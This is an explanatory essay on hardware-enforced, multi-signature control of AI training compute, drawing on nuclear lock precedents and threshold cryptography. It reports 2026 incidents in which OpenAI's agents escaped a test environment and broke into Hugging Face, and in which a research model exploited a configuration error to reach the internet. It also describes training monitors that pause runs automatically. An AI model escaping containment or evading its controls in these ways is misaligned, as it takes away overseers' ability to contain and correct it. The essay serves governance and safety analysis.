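# Multi-Party Technical Control of Compute as a Veto over AI Training

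## Why a stop decision might be put into hardware

Multi-party technical control of compute is a proposed way to govern the training of advanced AI systems. Compute means processing power, mainly the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Under the proposal, these chips would not run a large training job until several separate people or bodies, called keyholders, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. If enough keyholders withheld their signatures, the job could not start or continue. This would give the keyholders a technical veto, which the hardware would enforce regardless of the law.

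The hardest case for such a veto is a national AI project, in which a government funds and directs the development of the most advanced AI systems. Suppose the project has a safety board with the legal power to order a halt, and the board does so after seeing worrying test results from a half-trained model. The head of government believes that a rival country is close behind and orders the project to continue.

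The board's decision is only a document, and the head of government controls the site. The state pays the engineers, the guards answer to a chain of command that ends in the head of government's office, and the machines run any job an authorised engineer submits. Some of the staff might refuse, and a court might eventually side with the board, but the project can replace staff and continue training during the legal dispute. A decision by the head of government, or by officials acting for that person, to continue despite the board is an executive override. The case for hardware begins with this problem. If the chips needed the board's consent to compute, an order to the staff would no longer be enough to continue training.

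### What a training run needs

A training run is the long computation that produces or further trains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. A large run needs many thousands of chips, a network fast enough for them to work as one machine, and a lot of electricity and cooling. It also needs data, a training program, skilled people and, if the run is resuming after a halt, the weights saved when it stopped.

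In principle, a stop could be enforced by controlling data, programs, weights or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the best target because the other three are information, which is very easy to copy. It cites the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A board that tried to confiscate a training program would have to find every copy, and engineers who remembered the program could still rewrite it.

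Chips are different in four ways. Outsiders can detect them in bulk because large clusters use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an example from the time of the paper, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, and a chip busy with one job is not available for another. Anyone with access can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. Frontier developers also cannot easily do without chips. Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

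Cutting the power would not be enough to enforce a stop decision, because the government also guards the substation and could turn the power back on. A cryptographic approval depends on a secret, which can be kept somewhere the executive does not control.

The second of the four properties gives the power to exclude to whoever possesses the chips, and in a national project that is the government. By default, then, the head of government controls the compute and the board does not. A technical veto has to be able to block even a chip's owner from using it. Sastry and colleagues think this is more plausible in hardware than in software, which an owner can easily modify. They "hope" that a mechanism built into the chip would be hard and expensive to bypass, even for an untrustworthy possessor, because much of what makes advanced chips difficult to manufacture also makes them difficult to alter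 afterwards.

A lock on large training runs can keep a project from training its next model, but it does not take away the weights of the one it already has. Running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it did, perhaps only a few dozen chips by the same authors' estimate.

### How training stopped in 2026

Large training runs have stopped recently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might cross the "Critical" line for cybersecurity in its own safety rules.

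OpenAI paused only some of its training. It stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Outsiders could not tell which two weeks the pause covered, because the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard, *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*.

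The second pause came a month later, after OpenAI found that its agents could get past the controls meant to contain them. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported for the Associated Press that the company announced the pause on Friday 25 September. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found and cut frontier training off from the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

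OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), more than three weeks after it happened. The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes. They could examine OpenAI's systems and publish their findings, but OpenAI restarted training without waiting for approval from them or anyone else outside the company.

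OpenAI has also built something closer to a stop mechanism. Its monitoring systems track what models do during training and raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time, and reports that Anthropic has a similar tool, which blocks the suspect action and ends the task. Help Net Security describes the OpenAI rule a little differently, saying that staff are expected to pause the activity themselves unless they can show that the alert is false. The difference hardly matters to the question of override, because both versions restrain the model but not the management, which installed the mechanism and can presumably remove it.

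The pauses were genuine. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays to the company's research, and the company accepted them despite heavy competition. But the people who wanted the stop also ran the machines, and the company could end the pauses without anyone else's agreement, so they are weak evidence about whether a stop would survive an override. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in August that the field needed shared standards but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

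The White House did not want a slowdown. In mid-September, the heads of several leading AI companies called for one or signalled that they agreed with the idea. President Trump dismissed their concerns as a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days later he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews, and he praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He still held this position in November, when he told a summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form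 of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

In these remarks, Trump was talking about regulating private companies and about the race with China, not ordering anyone to keep training. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said explicitly that a company frightened by its own models was free to slow down and should stop pretending to need permission. The decision to stop and the refusal to stop never came into conflict, because they came from people in charge of different things.

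If the same laboratories were part of a national project, the president would be their employer, and the president's views about industrial policy would become instructions to the engineers. If the president's judgement were the only safeguard, nothing would protect against that judgement being wrong. A technical veto is meant to provide that protection, and one can want it without thinking badly of any particular president.

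### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a way for rivals to trust each other. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe twenty-nine lines of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. The twenty-fifth is "shareable execution control", which means giving several parties each control over part of a system's operation. Their simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several users have each entered a password. For people who would not trust cryptography alone, they also consider physically separating the parts of a system and giving them to different parties.

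In one scenario, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some control over Alpha's use of the technology and gets the same control over Beta's use in return. The two institutes are equals, and both want the bargain. A head of government dealing with a safety board, by contrast, outranks the board, may have inherited the arrangement from a predecessor, and gets nothing in exchange for honouring it.

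Critch and Krueger warn that parties who shut a system down too often would make it useless, and nobody would then bother to share it. If a society had come to depend on the system, those parties could also abuse the power to threaten a shutdown. Critch and Krueger would therefore give such access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make it revocable if somebody suspected abuse. This advice is sensible among equals, but revocation weakens the veto in a national project, because the head of government will be the first to suspect the board of abusing it. If the head of government also decides on revocation, the board can keep its veto only until the head of government objects to it.

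Four years later, Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to the chips that AI systems run on rather than to the systems themselves. They describe dividing a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties, or giving it to a third party, so that digital votes and vetoes decide how large amounts of compute are used, both for training models and for running finished ones. Chips with modified hardware and software would start a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically, so any one party could block the job by not signing. Other schemes require only some of the signatures, such as three out of five. Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent.

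They call all such technical enforcement mechanisms "highly speculative", say their robustness is unproven, and leave out many of the security and engineering details. They write that multi-party control in particular may be justified "only in extreme scenarios". They also expect any such mechanism to need ordinary enforcement alongside it, which is a difficulty in a national project, where the ordinary enforcers work for the executive.

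They raise two objections themselves. First, shared control stops a lone actor from taking a dangerous step, but it also gives each veto holder a great deal of power, and veto powers granted with good intentions have blocked worthwhile projects before. Second, keyholders need information about a training run to judge it, but sharing that information creates more places from which secrets can leak. They suggest looking into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

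The main difficulty in a national project, ahead of both objections, is that the keyholders may not be independent of the developer. The domestic keyholders that Sastry and colleagues have in mind are government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, who would restrain whoever wants to start a risky run. That works well enough when the developer is a private company, but when the developer is the state, a regulator may answer to the same person as the project does. If the regulator signs under threat of dismissal, the signature is still mathematically valid.

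### How to judge a lock

A lock can be judged by which ways of restarting training it denies to an executive who commands the site, and by how slow, expensive and visible the remaining ways are. This is more useful than asking whether the lock is unbreakable, because a government owns the building, employs the staff and can keep trying for a long time.

"Commands the site" is meant strictly. The executive has the guards, the budget, physical possession of the chips and the power to dismiss anyone whom the law does not protect, and perhaps some people whom it does. The routes open to such a person are of a few kinds:

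- getting the approvals after all, by persuading, pressing or replacing keyholders
- defeating the lock on the machines already there
- moving the work to machines that have no lock
- arranging the work so that it falls outside the rule about which runs need approval

Without any lock, restarting training takes one instruction and the time engineers need to reload the saved weights. It can also happen without outsiders knowing. OpenAI announced the end of its second pause voluntarily, 22 days after it happened.

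Of the three obstacles to an override, expense is probably the weakest, since a government that believes it must win an AI race will pay a lot to stay in it. Delay is more useful, but how useful depends on what can happen before it ends. Two weeks is of little use if a court needs three months to hear the board's case, while a year might outlast the emergency that the head of government had in mind, or their time in office. The override also has to be visible, because a legislature or a court can act during the delay only if it knows that somebody is working on one.

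The difficulty of getting around a lock also does not add up across routes, because an executive needs only one. The executive will take the easiest, counting the difficulty of keeping it secret. If a lock makes three routes ruinously slow but a fourth takes a week of quiet work, it gives the board a week's delay.

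## What nuclear locks and two-person rules control, and whom

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a nuclear precedent for shared control of compute, describing them as locks that need several authorised people to open them. The comparison is natural because nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a government locking its own most dangerous machines, a practice more than sixty years old. A lock restrains only the people who cannot get the code, so the precedent's value depends on who those people are.

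### The lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Steven Bellovin, 2004) lists those it should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure, and allies, who were the original worry.

The designs are secret, but a declassified proposal from 1961 gives the basic layout. Engineers would put a small coded switch deep inside the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket that a crew could reach. The switch would complete the arming circuit only when somebody entered the right code at the socket. Getting at the switch itself would mean taking the weapon apart and putting it back together.

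The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later versions let two people each know half of the combination. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed, and on some bombs the aircrew could work them from the cockpit. Six-digit codes came next, and the newest type in the public record takes twelve digits. Some PALs accept several codes for different purposes. One might unlock a whole group of weapons, another might give a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything, and a third might disable the weapon.

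A short code is poor protection against a thief with enough time. Four digits give 10,000 possible codes, and someone entering one every five seconds could try them all in about 14 hours. Designers therefore limited the number of wrong tries, and in later models too many wrong codes permanently disabled the weapon.

A thief could also try to bypass the lock. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began looking for a way to make a weapon useless to anyone who tampered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. In later designs, a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole weapon, and breaking through it irreparably damages the parts inside.

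Popular accounts often say that the newest PALs encrypt data the weapon needs in order to fire properly, so a thief who cut out the lock would still lack that data. This would be a stronger design than a switch in a circuit, but the public evidence for it is thin. The firmest statement, from 1987, is that the latest model used "cryptological techniques" in its switch and controller, which could mean several things.

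Opinions differ on how well these safeguards would hold up. Specialists wrote in 1987 that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. An admiral who described the programme to Congress in 1976 claimed only that it reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation. The government that owns a disabled weapon can still recover it, because the weapon goes back for reassembly to a plant that works for that government.

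### Kennedy's order

Before PALs, American control of the weapons in Europe could be very weak. An American inspection team visited airfields in Germany and Turkey and found aircraft ready for take-off with operational nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot left without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

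On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those in the hands of American forces. He had before him a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four things a lock might do, in increasing order of difficulty:

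1. stop a single psychotic individual
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim and that the equipment then available would help with the third. He wrote that fully achieving the fourth would require further work on weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

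In *The secret code is 00000000*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2004) writes that PALs were meant to address the danger that somebody would physically capture a weapon, and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". He argues that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept a device aimed at American generals. This is fair for missile crews in the United States, because Kennedy's order did not cover them. It is too strong as a general account, since Wiesner's third aim explicitly included American troops.

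Wiesner also told Kennedy that the code "could be held at any echelon of command", from a distant headquarters to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held the code, Wiesner noted, the weapons would be exactly as ready, and as poorly controlled, as before. The same hardware could therefore provide strict central control or almost none, depending on where the president and the commanders under him chose to keep the code.

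Installation was slow. Wiesner passed on an estimate that the full European programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project that status. Yet in 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and installing them took another two years. A president with full legal power over the armed forces could not get locks onto all his own weapons within a decade, so a safety board would be unwise to assume that a lock it had ordered was in place and working.

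### How a crew launches a Minuteman

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present and acting together for any sensitive act. Each must also know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The best-known example is the launch of a Minuteman, an American long-range missile that sits in an underground silo. Two officers in a buried launch control centre go through these steps:

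1. They receive an order containing an authorisation code.
2. They open a safe that has two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
3. They take out a sealed envelope and compare the code inside it with the code in the order. Both officers must agree that the order is valid.
4. They dial a separate unlock code, which arrives with the order, into a panel and turn a switch. The missiles can now accept a launch command.
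5. Each officer puts a key into a slot, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
6. A second crew, in another launch control centre, checks the order and turns its own two keys.

Carrying out a launch order thus requires four people to open four locks on safes and turn four launch keys. A rogue officer would need to persuade or overpower a colleague, and the two would then need a second pair in a different bunker. Even four conspirators would lack the unlock code, which comes only with the order.

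On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that a launch order is valid. Some of the keys are in safes that nobody on board can open until the order arrives with the combination.

The crews check only whether a launch order is genuine and have no say in whether it is wise. The procedure also has no step for checking whether the president who gave the order is sane. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

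### The code that everyone knew

The unlock code in the fourth step did not always come from outside. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a critic of nuclear policy, said that for years the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, chose the zeros because it worried more about the locks delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. The crews' checklist required them to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other number.

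Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally made sure the locks were installed. When Blair told him about the zeros in 2004, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The military told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with quotations from the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual told crews that the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the launch enable code from the control centres and fit panels that needed a code from outside. He said the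 picture of the panel that the Air Force had sent to Congress showed the replacement panel.

These quotations come through Blair, who was a party to the dispute, but his case is much stronger because he gave page numbers, while the military's reported denial was a single sentence. The passage about removing the code matters more than the zeros, because if the code was in the room with the crew, the lock was no obstacle to them, whatever the digits were.

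There is also a dispute about what to call the lock. Bellovin points out that it was not really a PAL, because a PAL is inside the warhead and this device controlled the missile, so anyone who removed the warhead would have left the lock behind. Indeed, a year after Kennedy's order for Europe, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on PALs for these missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Similarly, a lock on a data centre does not control chips that someone has carried out of it.

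The Air Force made the 1977 change partly to save money on crews. The official history that Blair later quoted ties the new panels to a plan under which fewer officers would stand more shifts, so the Air Force wanted to let one sleep while the other watched. Crews had already been sleeping on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and their superiors had ignored it. The Air Force put in a real lock once it wanted to relax the rule officially. Bellovin also credits Blair, who had been pressing the Air Force to consider terrorists seizing a launch centre.

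A safety board could easily find itself in McNamara's position. He relied on a lock run by the organisation it was meant to restrain, which had a sincere reason to want it out of the way, and he never checked it. A board's signature on a training run would be worthless unless the board could test, on the actual machines, that they do not run without it.

### The one person without a lock

All of these devices act on people below the president. The American nuclear command network exists to support the president's authority to order nuclear use. It consists of some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). According to a companion paper from the same service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order nuclear use, and neither can overrule the order.

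In an emergency, the president would confer with the secretary of defense and senior officers, who would describe the threat and the options. An aide who is always nearby carries a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president would pick one, or ask for another if there were time, and prove his identity with codes from a card he carries. The military would then send out the order. General Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision". Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were on the way.

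The codes on the card identify the president but do not unlock any weapon. To launch one, he needs officers to pass on the order and crews to turn the keys, and they might refuse. Military law requires officers to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The possibility of refusal may prevent a launch, but it is not a reliable safeguard, and much the same would be true of engineers on a national AI project who might refuse to restart a run.

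Presidential control of nuclear weapons was itself a safety measure at first. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), President Truman took personal charge of them in August 1945, when the weapons had no locks, partly to keep them from a trigger-happy general. The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948. In 1962, the year of his order on permissive action links (PALs), Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to use nuclear weapons to be the president's, but that "history had given him this power".

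Presidents have also been free to delegate the power to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use them in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Johnson cut these permissions back. The last formal one that Knight-Boyle found ended in 1992, but until 1997 some submarine crews still had the technical means to launch if they lost contact with their commanders. The last submarine missiles then received coded controls, which physically enforced the president's monopoly on launch authority.

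Sastry and colleagues are therefore right about the crews but wrong about PALs in general. A PAL requires a code, which may take two people to enter if someone has split it between them. The multiple consent in a Minuteman launch comes mostly from the two-person rule and the second crew, and all four officers answer to the same commander. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the American system as focused on preventing use before the president authorises it. Once the president does, the same machinery helps carry out the order. A faithful copy of this system in a national AI project would stop a rogue engineer from starting a large run but would not restrain the head of government. It might even make an override easier, because the engineers could no longer run the machines without the executive's code.

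Some members of Congress want to change the law. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills, most from 2025, including one to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons and another to make the secretary of defense notify Congress before carrying out certain orders. Even if they passed, Congress would be like a safety board that has legal power but no technical control over the computers.

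### When two governments share a weapon

A veto between equals has existed in nuclear affairs, but the equals were governments. Britain and Canada had American bases on their soil, and in 1952 they pressed for an assurance that the United States would not launch nuclear strikes from those bases without their consent. Truman's government agreed that use of the bases would be a "joint decision", but only "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which Knight-Boyle calls an escape clause. A more formal Anglo-American agreement in 1958 promised "every possible step" to consult, again depending on circumstances. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits". The American negotiators consistently aimed to leave the president free to act, and they succeeded.

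Dual-key control went further because it did not depend on a promise. Each of two governments held something the weapon needed to work, so neither could fire it alone, whatever the "circumstances". Britain's air force operated American-built Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963, and launching one required a key from a British officer and another from an American. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, also under dual-key control.

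Britain's veto was weak because it covered only the Thor missiles. The United States had bombers and other missiles elsewhere that needed no British key, and an American president who wanted to strike could have used those. A board that can lock one data centre has a similarly limited veto if the government owns another.

An American president could also give up the American key, which protected his power to decide. In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor passed on a paper (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*) which concluded that, in the event of hostilities, the president could transfer nuclear weapons to allies under whatever procedures he thought necessary for national defence.

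The Jupiter missiles in Turkey show how divided custody worked without a good lock. Turkey controlled the missiles and the United States controlled the warheads, but the warheads did not yet have PALs during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. With a working lock, an American officer could have refused a launch without destroying the missiles.

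The closest precedent for a technical veto over a government that holds the hardware came when the Soviet Union broke up and left Ukraine with the world's third largest stockpile of nuclear weapons. Ukraine had physical control of the weapons, but could not use them because Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed to their destruction in 1994, so it remains unknown how long the locks would have held against a determined effort by Ukrainian engineers.

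### What carries over to compute

Ukraine's case supports the central idea of a technical veto, which is that a government can have the site, the guards and the machines and still be unable to use the machines if it cannot reach the code. The lock was effective there because the code was held separately, as it was for American weapons in allied hands. Before 1977, Minuteman crews had the same kind of lock, but it did not restrain anyone because the code was not held separately from the crews.

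The nuclear designers' modest expectations of their locks also apply to locks on compute. Wiesner did not promise Kennedy that a lock would defeat a foreign power with plenty of time, and later tamper protections were meant to leave such a power with a broken weapon. Delay is still useful on a battlefield, because the owner may recapture the weapon or destroy it. Delay has some value to a safety board too, but a government with its own laboratories and chip engineers will need less time than a thief to defeat the lock.

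A lock on compute could give keyholders control for longer than a PAL does. A PAL needs the code only once, and nobody can control the weapon after it detonates. A training run can last for weeks or months, so the machines could require repeated approval, and a keyholder who saw bad test results halfway through could still stop the run.

These precedents don't show how a domestic body could restrain its own head of government, which is what a national project would need most. When the United States locked its weapons against its own crews, every code stayed within a chain of command that ended with the president. Nuclear locks did restrain the heads of government of other countries, but there the code was held by a foreign state with its own territory and army. A domestic safety board has neither, and its members live under the government they are supposed to stop. Wiesner advised that the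 code can go to any echelon, which means a head of government could also have it moved.

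## Dividing a key among several holders

Nuclear locks restrained the people who had the weapon only if someone else held the code. In a national AI project, a single keyholder would be a weak safeguard, because the executive would have only one person to win over, dismiss or rob. A threshold scheme, also called m-of-n, divides the power among n keyholders and lets any m of them, but no fewer, authorise an action.

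The keyholders share a signing key. Digital signatures use two linked numbers, a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. A chip that stores only the public key can check an approval but cannot produce one, and an engineer who takes the chip apart will not find the secret key. Anyone who obtains the whole secret key can approve any training run.

Ordinary locks are an impractical way to share access. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Each group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and the other six scientists must all have that key. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses school algebra instead of locks.

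### Hiding a number in a line

Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. To split a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it, a dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on the line.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 22 counts as 5. Let the secret be 7 and the random slope 5. The line is f(x) = 7 + 5x, and the shares are:

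- holder 1: f(1) = 12
- holder 2: f(2) = 17, which becomes 0
- holder 3: f(3) = 22, which becomes 5

Suppose holders 1 and 3 combine their shares. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. That change is over two steps, so the slope is 5. One step back from holder 1's point, at x = 0, the line's value is 12 − 5 = 7, which is the secret.

Holder 1's share shows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12; if it were 1, the slope would be 11; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the seventeen possible secrets. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all seventeen secrets are equally likely. The share therefore gives holder 1 no information about the secret, however fast their computer is. Anybody could guess a number below 17, but real keys have far too many possible values to try.

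Higher thresholds need polynomials of higher degree. A 3-of-n scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and an m-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree m − 1. Shamir was thinking of accidents as well as betrayal. Extra copies of a key protect against loss but make theft easier. With a 3-of-5 scheme, the owners can still recover the key if a fire destroys two shares, and a thief who copies two of the remaining three cannot.

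### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their magnetic cards into a device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. He notes that the device holds no secrets between signatures, so nobody has to protect it against inspection.

However, the device holds the whole key while it is signing. Someone who had altered it beforehand could keep a copy and no longer need the keyholders. In a national AI project, the government might well guard the building where the device is kept, so once the keyholders had approved one signature in good faith, the executive branch could sign without them.

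Threshold signatures remove this weakness, because the holders sign with their separate shares and never bring them together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, which works like this:

1. A coordinator chooses at least m holders. Each of them generates secret random numbers for this one signature and sends the coordinator a public commitment to them.
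2. The coordinator sends every chosen holder the message to sign, together with all the commitments.
3. Each holder checks the message and calculates a partial signature from their share and their random numbers.
4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures together to get the complete one.

Adding works because the key is a sum of the shares, each multiplied by a known number. In the example above, the key equals 10 times holder 1's share plus 8 times holder 3's share (120 + 40 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17). The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part, so each holder can do their own multiplication in private.

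The main part of a Schnorr signature, the kind FROST produces, is a random number plus the secret key times a "challenge", a number calculated partly from the message. Suppose the challenge is 3, and holders 1 and 3 pick the random numbers 5 and 9. Holder 1 calculates 5 + 3 × 10 × 12 = 365, which leaves 8 when divided by 17. Holder 3 calculates 9 + 3 × 8 × 5 = 129, which leaves 10. The coordinator adds 8 and 10 to get 18, which leaves 1. A single signer with the whole key, 7, and the random number 14 would calculate 14 + 3 × 7 = 35, which also leaves 1. The two holders get the same result as the single signer without anyone ever having the whole key.

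The coordinator sees the 8 and the 10 but cannot work back to the shares, because the random numbers disguise them. In the real protocol, each holder also uses a second random number, which prevents a type of forgery that worked against earlier methods. Holders must use fresh random numbers every time, because reusing them can expose the key.

A chip can check the finished signature with one public key, as if a single person had signed. According to Connolly and colleagues, even an attacker who controls the coordinator and m − 1 holders cannot forge a signature. They do not claim that FROST would resist a quantum computer, which is a drawback if the chips must enforce a veto for many years.

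If a single dealer creates the shares, the dealer knows the whole key and must delete it afterwards. Public commitments let each holder confirm that their share lies on the same curve as everyone else's, but they cannot prove that the dealer deleted the key. The alternative is distributed key generation, in which the holders create the key jointly and no one ever has all of it. A safety board should insist on this, because the obvious candidates for dealer are the project's own security staff, who work for the executive.

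### How many refusals make a veto

An executive who needs signatures from m of n key holders cannot go ahead with a training run once n − m + 1 of them refuse, because only m − 1 remain. Blocking a run takes three refusals in a 3-of-5 scheme, like the one Sastry and colleagues mention, two in a 4-of-5 scheme, and one in a 5-of-5 scheme.

Cryptographers usually treat refusal as a fault. The FROST specification describes a participant who will not sign as "misbehaving" and causing a denial of service, and suggests excluding that participant from future signings. A safety board, however, would divide a key so that its members could refuse. Excluding one objector does not lower the threshold, but a board that adopts standard software should check how that software treats members who refuse.

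A simple model illustrates the advantages and drawbacks of each threshold. Suppose that each of five holders has a 50% chance of yielding to pressure from the executive and a 95% chance of being reachable for an approval everyone wants.

| Scheme | Refusals needed to block | Executive gets enough keys, if holders decide independently | Executive gets enough keys, if one order sways all or none | A wanted approval succeeds |
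|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.977 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.774 |

Suppose five holders decide independently, and each is as likely to yield to an order as to refuse it. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, at least three holders yield in 16, at least four in 6, and all five in one. Raising the threshold therefore seems to add a lot of protection when the holders are independent. If all five would respond to the same order in the same way, raising it adds no protection and still makes wanted approvals harder to get.

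Real boards would fall in between. Suppose three of the five holders answer to one minister and always act together, while the other two are independent. The executive then succeeds with probability 0.375 in a 4-of-5 scheme and 0.125 in a 5-of-5 scheme, which are two and four times the figures for five independent holders. Firmer holders help more than a higher threshold does. If all five are independent and each yields with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, even a 3-of-5 scheme gives the executive only a 0.06 chance, and it remains easy to use. However, finding such holders is much harder than raising the threshold in the software.

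These figures are for one request. Suppose a training run needed a new approval every week for ten weeks, and the holders' absences were unrelated. Even if no holder refused, the run would finish without interruption 99% of the time under a 3-of-5 scheme, 80% under 4-of-5 and only 8% under 5-of-5.

The executive can also ask again after a refusal. If each holder in a 4-of-5 scheme decided by an independent coin flip every time, the executive would have a 0.87 probability of getting enough keys at least once in ten requests. This overstates the risk because people decide more consistently than that, but they do get tired of being pressed.

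The Ronin theft of 2022 is the standard example of why separate keys don't guarantee separate decision-makers. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, had nine keys, and any five could approve a withdrawal. One attacker gained control of five, and the resulting signatures were as valid as if five separate parties had agreed. An executive might likewise gain control of five keys if one contractor runs the computers that hold them.

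### The keys to the internet's root zone
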